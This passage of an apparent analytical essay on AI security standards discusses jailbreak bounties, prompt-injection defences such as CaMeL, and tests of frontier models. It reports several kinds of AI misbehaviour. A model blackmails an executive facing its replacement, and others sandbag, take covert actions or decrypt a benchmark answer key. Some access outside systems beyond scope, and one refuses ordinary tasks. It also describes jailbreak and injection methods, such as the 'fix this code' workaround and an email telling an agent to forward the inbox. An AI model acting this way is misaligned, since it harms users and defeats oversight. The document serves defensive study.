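| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A check on the model's internal activity, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It also reads the model's internal activity, so Ball and colleagues' theorems about outside filters don't cover it. But the evidence that it is stronger is fairly thin. If it had serious weaknesses at the same rate as the first system, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 prompts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

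A bounty also tests a system only against the people who take part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Attackers who can adapt to a published defence have usually got past it eventually, but the attack may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that avoid filters by breaking up the request and disguising the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

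OpenAI's bounties have similar rules but more secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get answers to five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Participants had to keep all their prompts and findings confidential. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private and doubled the reward, but did not report whether anyone had won. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be reckless. But OpenAI could still publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded, as Anthropic did.

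*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In tests in July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and $24 was enough in Grok's weakest area.

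The price of jailbreaking a model is the closest measure this field has to bits of security, and the gap between $24 and $14,000 is about nine bits. Price works well for comparing models tested under the same conditions, but it is less reliable as a guarantee, because once somebody shares a jailbreak, the next attacker pays almost nothing until the developer blocks it. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, assembled from defences used by other developers. This would be a process standard, so a company could install every required defence and still have a model that can be jailbroken for $24.

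### The dispute over "fix this code"

In June 2026, what counts as a violation became a question of government policy. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials heard within days of Fable 5's release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access.

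Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, to review the Amazon researchers' report. According to Moussouris, whom Willison (2026) quotes from The Atlantic, the researchers gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. The model refused to review it for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the researchers then took some further steps by hand. Moussouris, who said Anthropic was not paying her, called this "the model working as intended". Programmers need to repair insecure code, and a repair shows anyone who reads it where the weakness was.

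Government officials thought the danger was real. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complains that Anthropic did not take a request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company disputes part of this account, saying executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The two sides could have agreed on every word of the conversation and still disagreed about whether it was a violation, because there was no prior rule for code repair. HAWK's designers, by contrast, had stated in advance what an attacker must not be able to do. For Fable 5, the object being attacked and the attacker's access were clear enough, but a standard would also have needed a way to decide whether the attacker had won.

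### How far a narrower topic helps

Forbidding a whole topic makes violations easier to check. A biologist can usually tell whether an answer is about virology without guessing what the reader will do with it. Anthropic's launch rules for Fable 5 came close to forbidding biology as a whole. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the rules were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

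In August, Anthropic narrowed its restrictions on biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new rules cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could again ask about their symptoms or laboratory results. Constantin notes that the model still blocks some work with both good and bad uses, such as virology and toxicology. The new rules are clearly better for users but harder to check than a ban on biology, because an assessor now has to decide whether a question about an infection comes from a patient or a virologist.

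A fixed list of questions is even easier to check. A standards body could ask experts to write the questions and scoring sheets, and have an independent laboratory keep them secret so that developers can't train their models on them. The standards body could then give attackers 2,000 hours with the ordinary chat interface, and fail the model if any single jailbreak gets answers that score above half on every question. To stop developers from passing by making their models refuse everything, it could also limit how many harmless biology questions the model may refuse.

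Such a standard would be precise enough to refute, although the experts would still have to agree on the scoring sheets. It would cover only the listed questions, at that level of effort, and an attacker could avoid asking them by splitting a task into innocent parts. It would probably work best for weapons, where experts can name steps that hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask about. Experts would find the list much harder to write for cybersecurity, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers.

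## Security rules for AI agents enforced outside the model

A rule is easier to check if it concerns what a program does rather than what its words mean. Two experts may disagree about whether an answer on network security is harmful, but they can agree from a log that a program sent an email to an address outside the company. Rules about actions matter more now that developers are turning language models into agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email, web browsers and bank accounts. The software that connects a model to its tools can check each action the model proposes and block any that breaks a rule, whatever led the model to propose it.

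### An email that contains instructions

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise their unread email, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to ignore the previous task and forward the whole inbox to another address. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as a single stream of text, so it may follow the stranger's instruction instead of the user's. This attack is called prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

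Developers can train models to ignore such instructions. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become better at distinguishing instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable". Willison considers even blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade, because attackers will look for the 1% that work. If 1% of malicious emails work, an attacker who sends a thousand can expect about ten to succeed.

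### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

In March 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues introduced a defence called CaMeL. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023 that uses two language models. A privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't use tools.

Willison's design had a gap. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though the privileged model never processed the attacker's text.

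CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where data came from. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. The program fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model can't see it.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address from the email.
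4. The interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, labels the address as untrusted because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows email only to known contacts and this address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

If the email also contains an order to forward the inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards anything.

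### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central property, control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its actions stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can change which branch of the plan the agent follows but can't add a new one. For example, if the plan is to email the manager about any invoice over £500 and file the rest, a forged invoice can trigger the email but can't trigger a payment. CaMeL is also meant to apply its policy to every use of a tool.

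Such a claim is much easier to refute than a claim about harmful answers. It covers a particular interpreter and policy, and a violation would appear in the log as an action that the plan didn't contain or the policy didn't allow. The usual threat model, stated in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the attacker may control emails, web pages and files, but that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. The claim doesn't need to specify a number of bits of security, because repeated attempts don't help the attacker if the interpreter works correctly.

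Nobody has proved that CaMeL's interpreter works correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports leaks in it. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low, and emails an outsider if it is still true. The email would reveal that the balance is high, so CaMeL ought to block it. But CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, "rich" stays public, and the email goes out. An attacker could seldom get such code into a plan, since the privileged model writes the plan before any untrusted text arrives, but a security guarantee should hold even when a plan contains such code.

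Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved its security in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The theorem is roughly that changing secret data can't affect what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. It covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. Unless a plan explicitly marks untrusted data as trusted, even a fully compromised planning model can do only what the rules on the tools allow. The developer still has to write those rules and label the data sources correctly.

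### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, without protection, GPT-5.5 completed 89% of them and GPT-4.1 completed 75%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), compared with 59 under a less strict defence. The two sets of tests used different setups, so the gap between 30% and 89% is only a rough guide to how much CaMeL reduces task completion. In a cleaner comparison by Garby and colleagues, switching on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved the number of banking tasks completed, to 18 out of 48.

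CaMeL fails at some tasks partly because it must write the whole program before reading any data. If the user asks it to do whatever is on the list in Anna's email, the privileged model can't plan the steps. Security policies block other tasks, such as paying a bill, because this usually means sending money to an account number from an untrusted document, which is also what a thief would want the agent to do.

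CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. On a separate set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policy checks reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think such comparisons are unfair to CaMeL and similar systems. Many commercial agents ask a person to approve every important action, and the benchmarks don't count those approvals against them. An agent that tracks its data needs approval only for actions that might break a rule. In their tests, basic tracking cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a document, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten.

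This saves effort, but the user now has to notice if one of the ten tasks is malicious. Willison worries more generally that people who are repeatedly asked for approval will start to approve everything, and that most users can't write good security policies. Willison still finds writing them hard after two decades of work on application security.

### Attacks that break no rule

Garby and colleagues tested their own agent under attack in 1,296 runs, and the attack succeeded in two. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a bill and pay it, the attacker had replaced the bill, and the agent paid it as asked. To prevent this, the agent would have to recognise a fake bill or refuse to pay any bill it reads from a file. CaMeL's threat model excludes the same attack.

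In one test, CaMeL ran without policy checks and was asked to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could use any of them. Each action was technically part of the plan, so control-flow integrity held but no longer protected the user.

High scores can also reflect easy attacks. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs in the banking tests, the attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in a plan for that task. For example, an instruction to transfer money can't succeed if the user only asked for a summary of recent payments.

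Even with its policies on, CaMeL doesn't ensure that a summary is true. A malicious email can make the quarantined model misreport what a contract contains, and no policy stops CaMeL from showing the user that summary. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots have a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that fake cookie banners and slightly altered pixels got past the extra checks designed to catch them. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't block requests for help with a crime.

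### Secure agents that form an insecure team

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole group. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications over Slack. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator obeyed the instruction, but the coordinator passed it on as part of the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so it emailed the data to the outsider.

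Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if a team has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some ordinary request will break the team's control-flow integrity. They assume only that users can ask an agent to fetch something and pass it on. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, out of 949 attempts for each figure.

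| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low figures in the first column are limited evidence of security. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. GPT-5.5 resisted these attacks, but researchers have broken every frontier model they tested by adapting their attacks to it. The zeros for multi-CaMeL are more convincing because there is an argument for why the attacks should fail.

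### One security game for all AI systems

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) try to write a single security game that covers chatbots, classifiers and agents. They describe an AI system as a set of algorithms. In each round of learning, one algorithm collects data and another updates the model. An inference algorithm then takes a prompt, context (such as retrieved emails) and the model, and returns a result. A predicate φ, a yes-or-no rule, determines whether the result is acceptable.

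The model has two games. In the completeness game there is no attacker. An algorithm that can't see the model chooses a prompt and context, and the system must return an acceptable result with probability at least p. In the security game, an attacker tries to get an unacceptable result. Different versions let the attacker see the model, alter its training data, add text to the context or try out prompts beforehand. The attacker's advantage is

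P(unacceptable result) − (1 − p).

If p is 0.95 and an attack produces unacceptable results 30% of the time, its advantage is 0.25. Another predicate excludes trivial wins, such as when an attacker trains the model on claims that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can.

Villa and colleagues use this framework to argue that keeping training data confidential conflicts with usefulness. In the confidentiality game they examine, the attacker knows all but one of the training records and must tell which of two candidates is the missing one. They show that if no attacker can do this, a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs can't tell cats from dogs. The same conflict arises in differential privacy when ε is very small, which is why developers accept some leakage. Villa and colleagues would rather remove confidential records before training or forbid the system to reveal them,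 but acknowledge that someone must then identify which information is confidential.

Their modular theorem is more useful. Suppose an acceptable result must be both helpful and harmless. One system proposes a result, and another, which they call "boring", accepts or rejects it. If the first is complete and secure for helpfulness and the second for judging harmlessness, the combination is complete and secure for both. This is because an unacceptable final result means that at least one system has failed. If attackers can make one fail 2% of the time and the other 3%, the combination fails at most 5% of the time. A standards body could therefore test the two systems separately. But the theorem assumes that the boring system is secure, and Ball and colleagues' work on filters suggests that it may need about as much computing power as the system it checks.

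Representing a broad aim such as harmlessness by φ doesn't define it. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ, and that it depends on the application and on who sets the objectives. A referee could run every other step of the game but couldn't decide who won. People who disagree about whether an answer is harmful would also disagree about φ.

The framework still helps because it separates what the attacker can do from what counts as harm, φ, and shows that only φ is missing. For narrow rules, φ can be defined. One such rule is "The agent sent no file to anyone outside the company", which a short program can check against a list of staff addresses. CaMeL's policies are of this kind, so researchers can count violations without a panel of experts.

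### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from a program's actions to the effects of those actions on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model predicts what would happen after each possible action. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the AI system meets the specification. For an AI that controls a cooling plant, the world model would describe how temperatures respond to the pumps, and the specification might allow at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.

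Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs concern a simplified model rather than the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers his criticisms. Engineers used formal methods to show that the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson considers the most serious threats too complex to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Proofs about physical machines are also hard to check, because a buyer would need to know that their DNA synthesiser matches the one in the proof.

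Supporters reply that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof without an exact forecast or complete data about the starting conditions. Monitoring software can compare the predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup system if they don't match. These supporters also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. Other supporters add that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, much as they build bridges according to rules they understand. They would also ask for less than Dickson supposes, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make any pathogen on a list, which doesn't require simulating a human body.

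These answers work well for cooling plants and lists of pathogens, but they are much weaker for threats that work through people. A model of how voters react to a chatbot could avoid ever being wrong by allowing for almost any reaction, but then the verifier could approve almost nothing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that the three parts move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out the threats directly. The specification raises the same difficulty as φ, since a proof that an AI causes no unacceptable outcomes is only as good as the list of outcomes.

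### Proofs about code

Proofs about software itself have recently come to require much less work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. By comparison, experts spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4.

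The proofs are narrower than the phrase "verified software" might suggest. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, when they run one task at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. It doesn't show that the library does what its users want. But it covers every possible input up to that size, which no amount of testing could do.

Such proofs are possible because a programming language gives each instruction an exact meaning, and "never reads memory outside its own area" is a statement about those instructions. A language model is also a program, so in principle people could prove things about its calculations, but nobody knows how to write "doesn't deceive its user" as a statement about billions of numbers. The proofs are valuable because the proof checker would reject a wrong one, whoever had written it. Although Claude wrote them,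 they aren't evidence about Claude's own behaviour.

Verified code could still make AI systems safer, because a defence like CaMeL relies on its interpreter to apply a security policy to every action. If Claude can prove memory safety for 123 libraries, proving that an interpreter does this seems a realistic next step, although people would still have to choose the policy. Garby and colleagues have already proved something similar for their own language.

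### NIST's work on agents

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, including against prompt injection. In February it launched an initiative on standards for agents. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, meaning how an organisation can tell which agent is acting and what it is allowed to do. These documents collect views and propose work, but set no security requirements.

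A sensible first step is to give each agent its own identity. If an agent logs in to a bank with a customer's password, the bank's records can't show whether the customer or the agent made a payment. An agent with its own key could sign each request, and the bank could check the signature with methods that NIST has already standardised. The signature would prove which agent requested the payment, but the agent would also sign a request prompted by a stranger's email.

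## Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment

Rules enforced outside an agent limit what it can do with its tools, but developers also make safety claims about the model itself. They may claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended company network on its own, or that it could but will not, because its training has left it with no tendency to do so. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

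The second kind of claim matters more as models improve. If a model can't break into the network, its goals make little difference to the network's owner. Once it can, developers have to rely on its behavior, the safeguards around it, or both.

### Why a failed attempt doesn't prove inability

If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators know it has that ability, but a failure may only reflect a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. Evaluators therefore try to get the model's best performance, a process they call capability elicitation. They rewrite the prompt, allow more attempts, connect extra software or train the model further on examples of the task. The result is a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone else may get it to perform better.

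The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a test's result. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack 2% of the time. An evaluator who tries the attack ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success, and may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, and will usually know which attempt worked.

Cryptanalysis has a similar limitation because the best known attack gives only an upper bound on a scheme's strength, as HAWK showed. But cryptanalysts all work on the same target. AES has not changed since 2001, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that it is strong. Developers replace frontier models every few months, and a test of one model is weak evidence about the next. Even when the weights stay the same, users connect the model to tools that the evaluators never tried.

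A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied a simple version by training models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password would have underestimated the models' abilities. Further training on a few good examples often restored them in full.

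This is more encouraging for developers, who can retrain their models, than for outsiders, who have only the ordinary interface. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a capable model that was trying to look weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its argument that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

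### How quickly a fixed test dates

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Astra got that score with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, so almost 30 percentage points depended on the software around the model. An evaluator who used only the standard set-up would have considerably underestimated Astra.

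A test of dangerous abilities could become outdated as fast as ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't measure anything dangerous. Suppose a standards body had decided in March to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50%. That score would have seemed far out of reach, but the best models would have passed it within eight months. Regulators could then have learned little from the test about which of those models was more dangerous. NIST was able to spend more than seven years getting from its call for candidates to the ML-KEM standard because the mathematical problem stayed the same throughout.

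PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data kept secret from them, so that they can't score well by memorising answers. But later models will still get better at the task, so NIST will have to keep writing harder questions.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

If an evaluator runs 3,000 independent trials and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance that the model never does the forbidden thing is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so an evaluator who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound when none of them fail.

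A rate of 0.1% would still mean a million failures in a billion uses.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A test of 3,000 trials may be plenty when the failure is a chatbot being occasionally rude, but even the three billion trials in the last row may be too few when the failure could kill thousands of people. Nobody can carefully check that many transcripts.

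These figures also assume that the trials are independent random samples of real use, which they rarely are. An evaluator might get 3,000 trials by running 100 scenarios 30 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the repeats add little information, and the evidence is closer to that of 100 trials without a failure than 3,000. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to about 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

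NIST's report AI 800-3 addresses part of this problem with a statistical method for estimating a model's generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the wider population of questions that a benchmark represents. The report analyses results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model to estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions. Generalised accuracy is more informative than the score on one fixed list, but the wider population still consists of benchmark questions, which may be very different from what people will type into the model next year.

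Some of those people will be looking for a failure and may find one that random trials would almost certainly miss, as with rare bugs in ML-KEM software.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an incident rate depends on which trials people count. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. A fourth turned up later among transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, so the rate for all four cases is about one in 120 million.

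The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because it includes a huge number of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. The first rate is more relevant to a model with internet access, though even that sample was not random. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, who had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, so the failures were not independent. The first search also missed a case, so a search that finds no failures may have overlooked one.

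### Models that recognise tests

Evidence that a model will not do something dangerous comes from watching how it behaves. If the model can tell when it is being tested, it might behave well only during tests.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 0.92, so many of the tests must have looked artificial. The experiment resembles the cryptographer's distinguishing game, with the model as the attacker. A key-encapsulation mechanism would be insecure if an attacker could tell its real keys from random ones this easily.

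There is good evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email. Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested.

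That gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers didn't control which belief the model formed in each run. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) provides stronger evidence. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Altering that reasoning to make the model more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. So the training probably reduced covert actions, but by less than the fall to 0.4% suggests.

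Tests of ability can also give distorted results when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two of them, the model guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and then found and decrypted the answer key. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

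This breaks the fifth condition, that test results carry over to real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. The evaluator measures a failure rate of 1%. If the model correctly recognises real use, the rate there is 10%. If a later version recognises every test, the measured rate falls to zero, but the rate in real use is still 10%. Running more trials wouldn't reveal this, because the extra trials would be tests as well.

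A frontier model can learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably find such behaviour by reading the model's weights. A cipher such as AES doesn't have this problem, because it turns a given key and block into the same output in testing and in use. A dishonest manufacturer could build an encryption product that recognises NIST's tests, much as Volkswagen built diesel cars that recognised emissions tests. But the manufacturer would have to do that deliberately, and an inspector could look for it in the code.

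### When the test was real

Some of the best evidence about how models behave outside a sealed test comes from accidents. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

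Nine out of 43 is 21%, and allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. This rate applies to an agent whose safeguards were off and that had been told to break into a network, not to ordinary uses such as writing letters. It does show that a serious failure can be common in one setting yet almost never appear in a general test.

In each of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. If it believed this, it mistook a real system for a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Training models to behave well whenever a situation might be real would reduce both problems, but it could also make them refuse legitimate security work.

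Logs made it fairly easy to establish that these models had entered systems they shouldn't have, but it was harder to say whether that made them misaligned. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. If a standard defined the violation as "the agent accessed a system outside the agreed list", any competent person could check the logs for it, but they couldn't check in the same way whether the agent had bad goals.

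### METR's review of a "low" risk

In its August report, Anthropic tries to answer the broader question with a structured argument. It claims, for instance, that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed is "very unlikely". It bases this on four supporting claims, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. In each of these, Anthropic rates such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low".

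The four claims together provide less assurance if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the evidence for each claim would fail to reveal a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If these failures are independent, all four would occur together less than 1% of the time. But if several of the claims rely on tests that the model can recognise, the failures may occur together, and the figure could be close to 30%. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

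In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples withheld from the public version, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

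The reviewers' answer is a careful expert judgement, and probably more useful than any score available today. But it is not a conformance test, because nobody had agreed in advance which results would require a "no". Another group could read the same report and reach a different conclusion, and no rule would show which was right. For HAWK-512, by contrast, people only had to compare the new estimate with the minimum for its category.

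Readers also have to trust the terms on which the review was done. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. Even so, a company that can veto a review has some influence over it, and METR expects different terms in future.

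More access doesn't remove the need for judgement, because a threshold is only as precise as the method for deciding whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

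Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this is normal for the field (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. For example, it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark reflects a safer model or training that taught the model to do well on the benchmark. She expects the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced everywhere, but thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

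### What NIST's benchmark guidance specifies

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: defining what evaluators want to find out and choosing benchmarks that measure it, setting up and running the tests properly, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft also has a glossary so that laboratories can use terms consistently.

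For ARC-AGI-3, following such practices would mean reporting both of Astra's scores, 70.3% and 100%, with the set-up used for each. Readers could then see that the difference came from the software around the model.

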